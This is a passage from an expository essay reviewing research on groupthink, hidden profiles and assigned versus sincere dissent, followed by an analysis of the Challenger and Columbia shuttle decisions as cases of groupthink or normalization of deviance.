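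Other experimenters varied the rules under which groups made decisions. Esser describes an experiment by Kameda and Sugimori in which groups that had to be unanimous decided worse than groups that could decide by majority vote. In another experiment, Kroon and colleagues asked students to act as prison administrators dealing with a riot. Students who expected to be held accountable for the outcome found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. In a follow-up, accountability had similar effects on groups of men but not on groups of women.

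In 2000, Won-Woo Park ran the most ambitious laboratory test, trying to measure all 24 variables at once in 64 groups of four students. According to Rose, the results confirmed two of 23 predictions. Park's students were strangers in a role-play with nothing at stake, whereas Janis wrote about colleagues deciding on war. That difference could reasonably explain the weak result, but anyone who defends the theory this way has to look for support outside the laboratory.

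### Evidence from the archives

In 1979, Philip Tetlock compared real governments by coding leaders' public statements in three of Janis's groupthink cases (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and in the two decisions that Janis admired. In the groupthink cases, the leaders spoke about the issues in simpler terms and praised their own side more. Contrary to the theory, they were no harsher about their opponents, though Tetlock thought public statements might be too insensitive to reveal such a difference. The same doubt applies to his positive results. Kennedy's speeches did not reveal Schlesinger's objections to the Bay of Pigs invasion, for example, and a president defending a war has reasons to sound simple and confident whatever his advisers said in private.

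In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues turned instead to historians' books and articles about ten decisions. They used these accounts to do a Q-sort, in which raters sort a fixed set of statements by how well each one describes a group. They then compared each result with the pattern expected in an ideal case of groupthink. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications and his suspicion that Neville Chamberlain's cabinet had fallen into groupthink when it appeased Nazi Germany.

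Two of the ten cases help to answer the complaint about hindsight. Janis had suspected groupthink in President Ford's attempt to rescue the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship that Cambodian forces had seized, and in President Carter's attempt to rescue the American hostages in Iran. Both operations went badly, but the Q-sort showed careful deliberation in each, so a bad outcome did not always lead to a finding of groupthink. The method still depended on historians who knew the outcomes, and some of them may have read Janis.

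Tetlock's team also estimated the strength of each link in the causal chain. Structural and procedural faults, such as a biased leader or the lack of a methodical routine, strongly increased the search for agreement, which led to the symptoms of groupthink and then to defects in decision-making. Cohesion and a stressful situation had only weak effects. Clark McCauley's 1989 analysis of Janis's cases suggests one reason: every group was cohesive and under threat, including those that decided well, so neither condition could distinguish good decisions from bad.

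McCauley also asked whether members had privately accepted the group's view. He concluded that some had gone along without accepting it in the decisions on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, but that members believed what they said in Korea, Pearl Harbor, Watergate and the first stage of the missile crisis. If so, encouraging members to speak up could have done much good only in the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions.

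Gregory Herek, Janis and Paul Huth tested the last link, from a defective process to a bad outcome. They scored 19 international crises for the seven defects and found that decisions with more defects tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. The political scientists Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow returned to the same crises in *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996) to see what had produced the defects. Biased leadership, a lack of methodical procedures, an inflated view of the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity all predicted the defects, but homogeneity of the members did not.

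McCauley had reached the opposite conclusion about homogeneity, which he ranked among the best predictors, along with isolation and leaders who promote their own view. Both findings are weak evidence, because McCauley studied only eight decisions and both analyses concern small circles of senior American officials, who may have been too similar to one another for a comparison to show much. The seven defects also describe how a group searched and deliberated, so a diligent group with a shared blind spot will score well in a study that measures only those defects.

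*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) extended the work to 33 decisions, by Rose's count. The group's structure and handling of information were related to outcomes, while the situation it faced mattered very little. This makes it less likely that hard crises simply cause both poor deliberation and poor results. Schafer and Crichlow's 2010 book, *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, covers 39 cases from nine administrations and adds the personalities of leaders. In a review, Fulton (2010) praised the book's statistics but called its title misleading. The complaint is understandable, because the best-supported finding in this research is one people already believed before Janis, that careful procedure leads to better outcomes.

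### Symptoms in successful teams

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, tested the theory in companies. They asked 108 employees in 30 teams to think of a crisis their team had faced in the past year and to rate how the team had behaved. The symptoms formed two separate clusters. One consisted of pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalization. The other, which Choi and Kim called group identity, consisted of feelings of invulnerability, morality and unanimity.

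Roughly as Janis would predict, the first cluster was associated with defective decision-making, though its link with poor performance was too weak to be statistically significant. Group identity was associated with fewer defects and better performance (r = .47). To reduce the risk that cheerful people had simply rated everything highly, Choi and Kim compared identity ratings from half of each team's members with performance ratings from the other half.

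They acknowledge that people who have survived a crisis may remember more harmony than there was. The wording of the questions is also a problem. One item in the group identity scale reads "We were confident that we could produce high-quality solutions." A competent team could accurately agree with that. Janis wrote of an *illusion* of invulnerability and an *illusion* of unanimity, and a questionnaire about confidence and agreement can't show whether either is an illusion. But his own method has the same difficulty, since an analyst who finds a confident, united group in the archives usually relies on what happened next to conclude that its confidence was misplaced.

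### Three verdicts on the same evidence

Aldag and Fuller reviewed the research in 1993 and found little support for the full model. No study had tested all of it, and no study's results had all agreed with it. They also objected to the fallback position that a few symptoms are enough to diagnose groupthink. Confidence in a decision and pressure to agree are common in groups of all kinds, and agreement is useful when the majority is right. Self-censorship and mindguarding are more distinctive. Aldag and Fuller proposed replacing Janis's model with a broader one of group problem-solving, and by 1998, according to Turner and Pratkanis, they thought the theory had outlived its usefulness.

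In 1998, Esser thought it was too early to judge the theory. He regarded groupthink as a syndrome, which an analyst can recognize without finding every sign. A group with no enemy, for example, can't hold stereotypes about one. He listed ten confirmed cases of groupthink and five in which groups had avoided it. Turner and Pratkanis were about as critical of the evidence as Aldag and Fuller, but they wanted to rebuild the theory around how groups protect their image.

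The reviewers disagree mainly about what the theory is. Under Janis's strict rule of 1989, Aldag and Fuller are right, because no experiment has produced the full set of symptoms, causes and consequences. Esser's looser standard fits the messiness of real groups better, but it makes the theory much harder to refute, because if any few symptoms count as groupthink, nearly every failed committee has it, and so do many successful ones. The evidence better supports a smaller claim, that leaders who take sides and poor procedures narrow what a group considers, but it hasn't established that cohesion plays a part.

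### Groupthink without cohesion

Robert Baron interpreted the weak results differently. In *So Right It's Wrong* (2005), he argued that Janis had described the symptoms well but was wrong about where they occur. Suppressed dissent, one-sided discussion and overconfidence appear in groups making ordinary decisions, even when there is no crisis and the members are not especially close. If so, comparing friends with strangers would reveal little, because both groups already have the symptoms. Baron replaced Janis's conditions with three that are easier to meet: members identify with the group, they can tell which view it favours, and they lack confidence in their own judgement.

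Asch's results fit Baron's view, since his subjects deferred to people they had no particular attachment to. So do the groups in the last row of Turner and colleagues' table, which decided as badly as any others even though they were under no threat and their members had just listed their differences. But if the symptoms are found nearly everywhere, their presence can't explain why one group of advisers ends in disaster and another does not. That would have to depend on how strong the symptoms are, or simply on whether the view that everyone settles on happens to be wrong.

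Janis's theory implies that groupthink should be rare in a group whose members have no social ties. Baron's theory gives less reason to expect this. His first condition is identification with the group, and Deutsch and Gerard's experiment with teams competing for theatre tickets suggests that people may meet it easily. Even a member who cares nothing for the group can take the others' agreement as evidence. Instances of a language model have no friendships to protect, but an instance that reads the others' answers before giving its own is exposed to this informational influence. Experiments on students can't establish how far it would change its answer as a result.

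## Unshared facts and the value of dissent, 1985–2012

Janis and Baron were both concerned with members who hold back their doubts. But a group can also choose badly when nobody has any doubts, because the evidence against its choice is scattered among the members and each has too little of it to see the problem. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts that all the members know favour a wrong option, and the group could identify the right one if members shared what each of them alone knows.

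### Three members and two candidates

Suppose three members of the charity's committee, Maria, Tom and Priya, have to appoint a director. They have interviewed two candidates, Adams and Baker, and each member has also phoned a different former colleague of Adams. The table lists what each member knows. Every fact favours one candidate, and all the facts matter equally.

| Fact | Maria | Tom | Priya |
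|---|---|---|---|
| Adams has run a charity before | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Adams rescued a failing budget | ✓ | | |
| Adams rarely lost staff | ✓ | | |
| Adams won a large grant | | ✓ | |
| Adams uncovered a fraud | | ✓ | |
| Adams trained younger managers | | | ✓ |
| Adams handled a complaint well | | | ✓ |
| Baker interviewed well | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Baker lives nearby | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Baker can start at once | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
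| Baker knows the sports programme | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| **Points for Adams / Baker** | **3 / 4** | **3 / 4** | **3 / 4** |

Each member of the group knows the same four points in favour of Baker, but only three of the seven in favour of Adams. Each therefore sees Baker ahead, although together they know more in favour of Adams. Stasser and Titus (1985) used the same arrangement, with letters in place of facts, to explain the problem in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

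All three sincerely prefer Baker, so this is a shared blind spot rather than a conformity failure. Unlike the graduates of the bookkeeping course, they can correct it without outside help by telling each other what they heard on the telephone.

### Stasser and Titus's experiment

Stasser and Titus tested whether groups pool facts that only some members have. They put students into groups of four and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, though the group together had all eight.

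When every member had all the information, 83 percent of the 18 groups chose option A. When the members had different parts of it, only 18 percent of 38 groups did. The experimenters had warned the students that others in their group might know things they didn't.

Discussion often strengthened the initial mistake. Among students whose facts all pointed towards B, support for B rose from 61 percent before discussion to 75 percent afterwards. They also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points than before, although most had read those points at the start. Only seven groups with divided information chose A, and each had at least two members who had preferred A from the beginning.

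One weakness of the experiment is that A was "best" only by a count of characteristics that other students had rated as good or bad. Even with full information, a third of the students initially preferred someone else. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes dealt with this in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* by giving each characteristic a fixed rating and paying people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. A common goal and a reward for reaching it were not enough to bring out the unshared facts. Toma and Butera point out in *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* that members of real organizations often have competing interests too, which may give them a reason to withhold facts.

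A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that decision quality in the meta-analysis had a correlation of .56 with how fully members pooled their unshared facts, but only .25 with how much they concentrated the discussion on those facts. This suggests that a group gains more by sharing every fact once than by dwelling on a few. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that decision quality depended only on how much unshared information the group discussed.

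### Why the facts stay hidden

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose that Maria, Tom and Priya each have an even chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only Tom knows will come up half the time. A fact that all three know will come up seven times out of eight, because it is left out only if none of them mentions it. Baker's strengths will therefore get disproportionate attention even if the members feel no social pressure.

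But it can't be the whole explanation. Maria's colleagues know four points in Adams's favour that she hasn't heard, and each has an even chance of being mentioned. She needs only two to put Adams ahead, so if she added up what she knew at the end of the meeting, she would switch to Adams 69 percent of the time. An even chance isn't too generous an assumption. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which groups mentioned 79 percent of the shared facts and 55 percent of the unshared ones, and about two thirds of the groups still chose the wrong candidate.

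Members also defend their first preference by bringing up facts that support it and judging new facts in light of it. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt studied this bias apart from the effects of a meeting. They gave people partial information about job candidates, then a record of a discussion that included every fact. These readers had all the information and no colleagues to please, but they hardly ever found the best candidate. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason alone, even if they exchanged everything they knew.

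Knowing what others prefer makes people less likely to solve a hidden profile. In a 2010 experiment by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, described by Nicholson and colleagues, 61 percent of participants found the solution when they did not know their colleagues' preferences. Only 28 percent did when they had seen those preferences, even if one of them was for the right option. Among face-to-face groups, 40 percent succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, and 7 percent when they began with preferences.

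A third explanation is that shared facts seem more credible. If Maria says that Baker interviewed well, Tom and Priya can confirm it, but nobody can confirm what Priya heard about a complaint. Some extra trust in corroborated facts is reasonable. However, shared facts also come up repeatedly, as when three members all praise the same interview, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes the failure to people's inability to discount this repetition.

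These explanations are compatible and suggest different remedies from Janis's. According to Nicholson and colleagues, changing the size of the group or making it accountable to outsiders brought no improvement. Training members to be vigilant about information led them to share more facts but not to make better decisions. Requiring groups to rank all the options improved both, as did making it clear which member knew what. Priya is more likely to report her telephone call if the others know she made one and ask her about it.

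One remedy resembles Janis's advice to welcome criticism. Postmes, Spears and Cihangir found in 2001 that groups with a norm of critical thinking did better on a hidden profile than groups with a norm of consensus. Nicholson and colleagues also improved decisions by asking groups to imagine that their choice had failed and to explain why.

### Disagreement when nobody is right

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. In some groups, they gave two members facts that favoured B and gave the other two members facts that favoured C, hoping that the argument would draw out the case for A. Only 12 percent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 percent of the groups in which everyone's facts favoured B. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

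Giving people conflicting facts did not reliably make them disagree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite an estimate that the students' actual preferences matched the intended pattern in at most 15 of the 57 groups. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2002) looked at actual preferences instead. None of their like-minded groups solved the hidden profile, compared with 5 percent of groups with a lone dissenter and half of the groups in which all three members disagreed. But with three members and three options, complete disagreement meant that one member must have been right from the start. Those groups might have succeeded because a member had the right answer, not because they disagreed.

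The 2006 experiment separated the two by adding a fourth option. Students had to choose a pilot for an airline's long-distance flights. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the other three candidates each had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw three good and three bad points for the best candidate, and four good and two bad points for each of the others. After the students privately named their choices, the experimenters used those choices to form groups of three. They told the groups that one candidate was clearly the best and that each member had some unique information.

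| Group | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed and nobody was right | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

As the second row shows, twelve groups chose a candidate whom none of their members had wanted at the start. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

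Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 percent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for the like-minded groups. In one like-minded group, the members named their preferences, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any facts. Four of the like-minded groups never mentioned a fact about the best candidate. The advantage of the groups in the second row disappeared once the researchers statistically controlled for how much the members had said about that candidate. Members arguing over two poor candidates apparently said more about the others as well, and so came across the good one.

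Longer discussion may not be enough, since Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which groups talked more without deciding better. In their own study, groups whose members disagreed were also less biased towards repeating shared facts and facts that supported the speaker's own choice. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) presents a general model in which groups need to discuss and process information both more intensively and with less bias.

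The effect in the second row is real but modest. Three quarters of the groups in that row still chose badly, and a gap as large as the one between the first two rows would appear about four times in a hundred even if disagreement made no difference. The researchers also couldn't assign preferences at random. They built like-minded groups whenever enough students agreed, and the students who had picked the best candidate may have been better at the task. That might explain some of the 62 percent in the third row, but it matters less for the second row, where everyone had started with a wrong answer.

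### Assigned dissent and sincere dissent

A group whose members agree can't produce disagreement on demand, so managers often assign someone to object. Janis recommended appointing a devil's advocate. The Catholic Church used one from 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and gave up the traditional position in 1983. In another technique, dialectical inquiry, the objector criticizes the group's plan and proposes a rival one.

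In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues found that both techniques led to better decisions than ordinary discussion aimed at consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, explained the result by comparing groups with their own members. Groups that used either technique produced better recommendations and identified better assumptions than their average member did alone, while consensus groups showed no clear improvement over their average member.

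It is less clear whether dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy is better. Schweiger and colleagues found that dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy did, although the groups using it took longer to finish a plan. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes experiments with students and experienced managers in which dialectical inquiry did best. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and concluded that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies in organizations support dialectical inquiry. Unlike the experiments, the case studies involved real executives with leaders in charge, but they are weaker evidence about cause, so a manager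 can reasonably use either technique.

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that either could replace a person who really disagrees. Nemeth describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, people separated by partitions used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should receive. All the participants favoured a low sum. Each saw messages that seemed to come from three colleagues, but the experimenters had written them. In some groups, one "colleague" argued for a high sum, apparently out of conviction. In others, the same "colleague" made identical arguments after the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate.

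Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides and produced more thoughts of their own, instead of paraphrasing what they had read. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position, and the exercise seemed to help them convince themselves that it was right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether it matters if people think a devil's advocate believes the arguments. Some participants knew that the advocate privately agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate privately disagreed, and some did not know either way. They then listed solutions to a management problem. The three versions of the role had about the same effect. Participants who had instead faced a sincere dissenter, who made the same case unprompted,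 came up with more and better solutions than those in any of the three groups.

Nemeth offers two explanations. A role-player shows no courage, so the others see less reason to wonder whether they might be wrong. The others also can't persuade someone who is acting a part to change position, so they don't engage with the arguments in the same way.

These results are compatible with Schweiger's. Schweiger and colleagues compared an assigned objector with ordinary discussion and measured a group's recommendations. Nemeth and colleagues compared an assigned objector with a sincere one and measured what individuals wrote afterwards, without a group decision. An assigned objector could be better than none and still worse than a sincere one. Nemeth's participants were also reading a script that couldn't respond to them. A live devil's advocate might do better by answering their objections, but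 might equally do worse once they noticed that nothing they said had any effect.

Later experiments with hidden profiles support a limited role for assigned dissent. In a 2006 experiment, Greitemeyer and colleagues told each member of a three-person group to argue for a different candidate. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the groups brought up more unshared facts but made no better decisions. In another experiment, Roberto and two colleagues (2012) gave groups a mystery to solve. In some groups, they asked one member to act as devil's advocate by questioning assumptions and probing the others' reasoning. These groups solved the mystery more often. But they also had more personal friction, and *Uncovering hidden profiles*, which reports the experiment, warns that the benefit may shrink when the shared facts are more misleading.

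### What a dissenter adds

Some dissenters know something the others don't. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues mention two experiments from the 1990s in which one member had all the information and the others had only part of it. Groups solved more hidden profiles when they listened to that member. A devil's advocate who has read only what everyone else has read can't help in this way.

A dissenter can also make the others examine more closely what they already know. Good evidence of this comes from the twelve groups that chose the best pilot even though no member had favored that pilot at the start. Dissent can also make other people more willing to speak, as it did in Asch's experiments.

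Permission to object might have been enough for Maria at the budget meeting, but it wouldn't help the committee that is about to appoint Baker, because none of its three members has an objection. An argument might help them by bringing out the telephone calls. If Baker lost a previous job for misconduct and none of them knows it, though, even a long and honest argument can't reveal that fact unless it makes one of them uneasy enough to telephone Baker's former employer.

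## The Challenger launch decision: groupthink or normalization of deviance, 1986–2003

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued that *Challenger* should not fly the next morning because of the cold. Their managers overruled them. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Some psychologists read the decision to launch Challenger as groupthink. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributed it to the normalization of deviance, in which an organization, following its own rules, gradually comes to accept signs of danger as normal. Both sides relied heavily on the same testimony and documents, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident gathered in 1986.

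### The joint and its O-rings

Each booster reached the launch site in four segments, which workers stacked. The lower rim of each segment fitted into a channel around the top of the one below. Two rubber O-rings, a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around this "field joint" to keep burning gas inside, and a layer of putty shielded them from the heat. At ignition, gas pressure pushed the first ring, called the primary, into the gap between the metal parts. The second ring was meant as a backup.

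The seal had to form quickly, because the rising pressure also bent the metal and widened the gap. The Commission found that the gap was almost fully open after six tenths of a second. Cold rubber springs back slowly, so a cold ring may not follow the metal as it moves away. The joint that failed on *Challenger* was at about 28°F. In 1985, Thiokol had tested the effect of temperature by squeezing a ring between metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it still hadn't regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

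Ships recovered the boosters after 23 of the 24 earlier flights, and engineers found damage in the field joints from seven of those flights. "Erosion" means that hot gas had eaten away part of an O-ring, and "blow-by" means that gas had got past the primary O-ring before it sealed.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage in the field joints |
|---|---|---|
| January 1985 | 53°F | Erosion and blow-by in two joints |
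| February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion |
| January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion |
| April 1984 | 63°F | Signs of heat on a ring |
| November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion |
| August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion |
| October 1985 | 75°F | Blow-by in two joints |

### How damage became acceptable

Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". His branch chief raised similar objections in two memos, and the Commission found no reply to the second.

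By 1982 Marshall's managers had accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened. They reclassified the joint as one that could destroy the shuttle if a single seal failed. NASA's rules required a backup, so headquarters signed a waiver. Managers at Marshall and Thiokol continued to say that the second ring would serve as a backup in most circumstances.

When erosion reappeared in 1984, Thiokol calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Thiokol and Marshall accepted this margin of about 5 percent as a reason to keep flying. In April 1985, a primary ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for every flight that followed.

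The warnings also lost detail as they moved up the hierarchy. After the cold flight of January 1985, Thiokol and Marshall prepared an 18-page briefing that named low temperature as a factor. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was a one-page chart that didn't mention temperature.

Some engineers at Thiokol were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, the company's specialist on the seals, warned in a memorandum that a failure in a field joint could kill people. By December, Robert Ebeling, another member of the team working on the seals, thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had solved the problem. Asked later whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

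### The night of 27 January

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling heard that the temperature in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight and called his colleagues together. At 8:45 that evening, Florida time, Thiokol's staff in Utah began a conference call with NASA managers and engineers in Alabama and Florida. Thirty-four people took part.

Boisjoly said he had seen grease black with soot between the rings after the 53°F flight. When asked to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't, but he did say that the cold was "away from goodness". Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left far more soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the rings below 53°F.

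Mulloy challenged Thiokol's recommendation. NASA had no launch rule about joint temperature, and he thought Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. He said such a rule might force NASA to wait until April, though he later wasn't sure when he had said this and doubted that anyone outside Florida had heard it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, asked for five minutes off the line.

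The break lasted half an hour. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed them his photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that a ring could lose three times as much rubber as in the worst previous case and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

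Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove its motors were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and Thiokol could not do so.

At about eleven o'clock Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, had urged the NASA managers beside him to delay the launch during the break, and did so again after the call. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but they didn't mention the O-rings. The Commission later asked Aldrich and three other senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections before the launch, and all four said no.

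### What the flight record could show

The people on the call compared temperatures only for the flights with damage. As the table shows, these ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The Commission added the flights without damage, all of which had taken place at 66°F or above. Damage had occurred on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. (The 20 include one whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

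The leak test was another possible cause of the damage. Before each launch, technicians tested the seals by pumping air between the two rings, and in early 1984 they began to use a higher pressure in the field joints. The higher pressure blew holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the primary ring. All four cold flights came after this change, but so did 11 warmer flights, only two of which had field-joint damage. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would all have been among the six damaged ones in this period only about one time in 90. The evidence that cold contributed to the damage was therefore quite strong, even allowing for the leak test.

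All the damaged flights had landed safely, however, so damage did not always lead to disaster. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, used the data from before the accident to estimate the chance of a catastrophic failure. They put it at 13 percent or more for a launch at 31°F, and found that waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent. The first figure is uncertain because it extends the trend to 22 degrees below the coldest previous flight. The University of Waterloo uses the introduction to their article to teach students what can happen when people judge a trend from only part of the data.

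A 13 percent risk would have been an excellent reason to wait, but at that risk *Challenger* would probably have survived. Even a perfect chart could not have proved that the seals would fail, and five of the six field joints did hold.

Nobody on either side suggested including the flights without damage, even though Thiokol had the records and its engineers had every reason to look for a trend. Encouraging the engineers to speak more freely would not have helped, because they were already making every argument they could think of. They needed someone who habitually asked what had happened on the other flights.

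### The groupthink reading

Esser and Lindoerfer (1989), in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*, found 88 relevant statements in the Commission's report and coded each as evidence for or against one of the causes or consequences of groupthink that Janis had described. Supporting statements outnumbered opposing ones by two to one, and the ratio rose in the last 24 hours before the launch.

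Moorhead, Ference and Neck (1991), in *Group Decision Fiascoes Continue*, matched episodes to Janis's symptoms of groupthink instead. Mason's remark about the hat fits pressure on a dissenter. The silence after Reinartz's question, which the others could mistake for agreement, fits self-censorship. The paper also added two conditions to the theory, time pressure and the leader's style, that affect whether a group's characteristics lead to groupthink.

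The two-to-one ratio is hard to interpret without a comparison. Nobody had coded the discussions before a successful launch, which might have contained just as many signs of confidence and pressure. Matching episodes to symptoms has a different weakness, because one act can fit several explanations. For instance, Mulloy kept the dispute from Aldrich, which makes him look like one of Janis's mindguards. But Mulloy testified that the question belonged at his level, that Thiokol and Marshall had settled it, and that no launch rule had been broken.

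Some people did stay silent. The Online Ethics Center notes that Ebeling, who agreed with Boisjoly and Thompson, did not confront the managers that night, and said in 1996 that he should have done more. The engineers' silence at the end of the call also mattered. William Lucas, Marshall's director, heard the next morning that everyone had agreed. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers almost unanimously opposed launching. A private poll of the engineers would probably have exposed this conformity failure.

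Groupthink explains the half hour before that less well. Boisjoly and Thompson spoke plainly and repeatedly to the people making the decision, who did not change their minds. The participants also showed little of the cohesion that Janis's theory requires. They worked for a supplier and its customer and sat in three different states. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves "to accommodate a major customer". Commercial pressure can make people give way just as a wish for harmony can, but it needs different remedies, since having the chair speak last would not have changed NASA's position as Thiokol's customer.

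### Vaughan's reading

Vaughan published *The Challenger Launch Decision* in 1996, after years of studying the records. She had expected to find that managers knowingly broke safety rules under pressure to launch. She came to think that they had mostly followed the rules, and that this was how the danger had grown.

In her account, the engineers and managers responsible for the boosters repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, studied it and formally accepted the risk, and then the shuttle flew safely. The damage they had accepted became part of the experience they used to judge the next case. Warnings arrived one at a time, often alongside reassuring results, so no single decision looked reckless. By January 1986 they considered a partly burned ring normal if the burn was within the expected range, even though the rings should never have burned at all.

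Vaughan also thought the engineers lost the argument because arguments had to be backed by numbers in NASA's technical culture, and Boisjoly couldn't supply them. On this view, Mulloy and Hardy believed they were being rigorous. Mulloy also cited evidence for their side, two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, though in a test rig rather than a real joint.

Boisjoly's testimony supports Vaughan on an important point, because it shows that even the strongest opponent of the launch had come to accept flights with some erosion, as long as the weather was no colder than before. He told the Commission that the laboratory tests were his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". Similarly, seven weeks before the accident, McDonald signed a letter asking NASA to close its file on the erosion problem, although Thiokol hadn't finished working on a solution. Brian Russell,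 the engineer who had asked McDonald to make the request, told the Commission he did so because he had been asked to.

But the record is messier than Vaughan's account suggests. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office, and it didn't. Not everyone came to see the damage as normal, either. Ray objected in 1977, and his warning reached the right office but changed nothing, like the engineers' objections in 1986. Ebeling wanted to stop shipping motors, but his warning didn't go beyond his colleagues. Normalization describes the organization's official position better than the beliefs of everyone in it.

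Groupthink fits the silence at the end of the call, but Vaughan's theory better explains why experienced managers found the engineers' case weak and why the engineers had to prove the danger. The people who approved the flights wrongly believed that damage within past experience was safe, though a few engineers elsewhere in the organization recognized the error. A secret ballot on 27 January might well have stopped the launch, but one held a year earlier might not have grounded the shuttle, when even Boisjoly was willing to keep flying in mild weather.

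### *Columbia*

After the accident NASA redesigned the joint, which did not fail again, and set up a new safety office. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its 2003 report that the foam's history was much like that of the O-rings. The design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris, but foam had come off on most flights for which there were pictures. Large pieces had fallen from the same place on at least six earlier flights. Because every damaged shuttle had come home, managers had begun to regard foam strikes as a repair job between missions.

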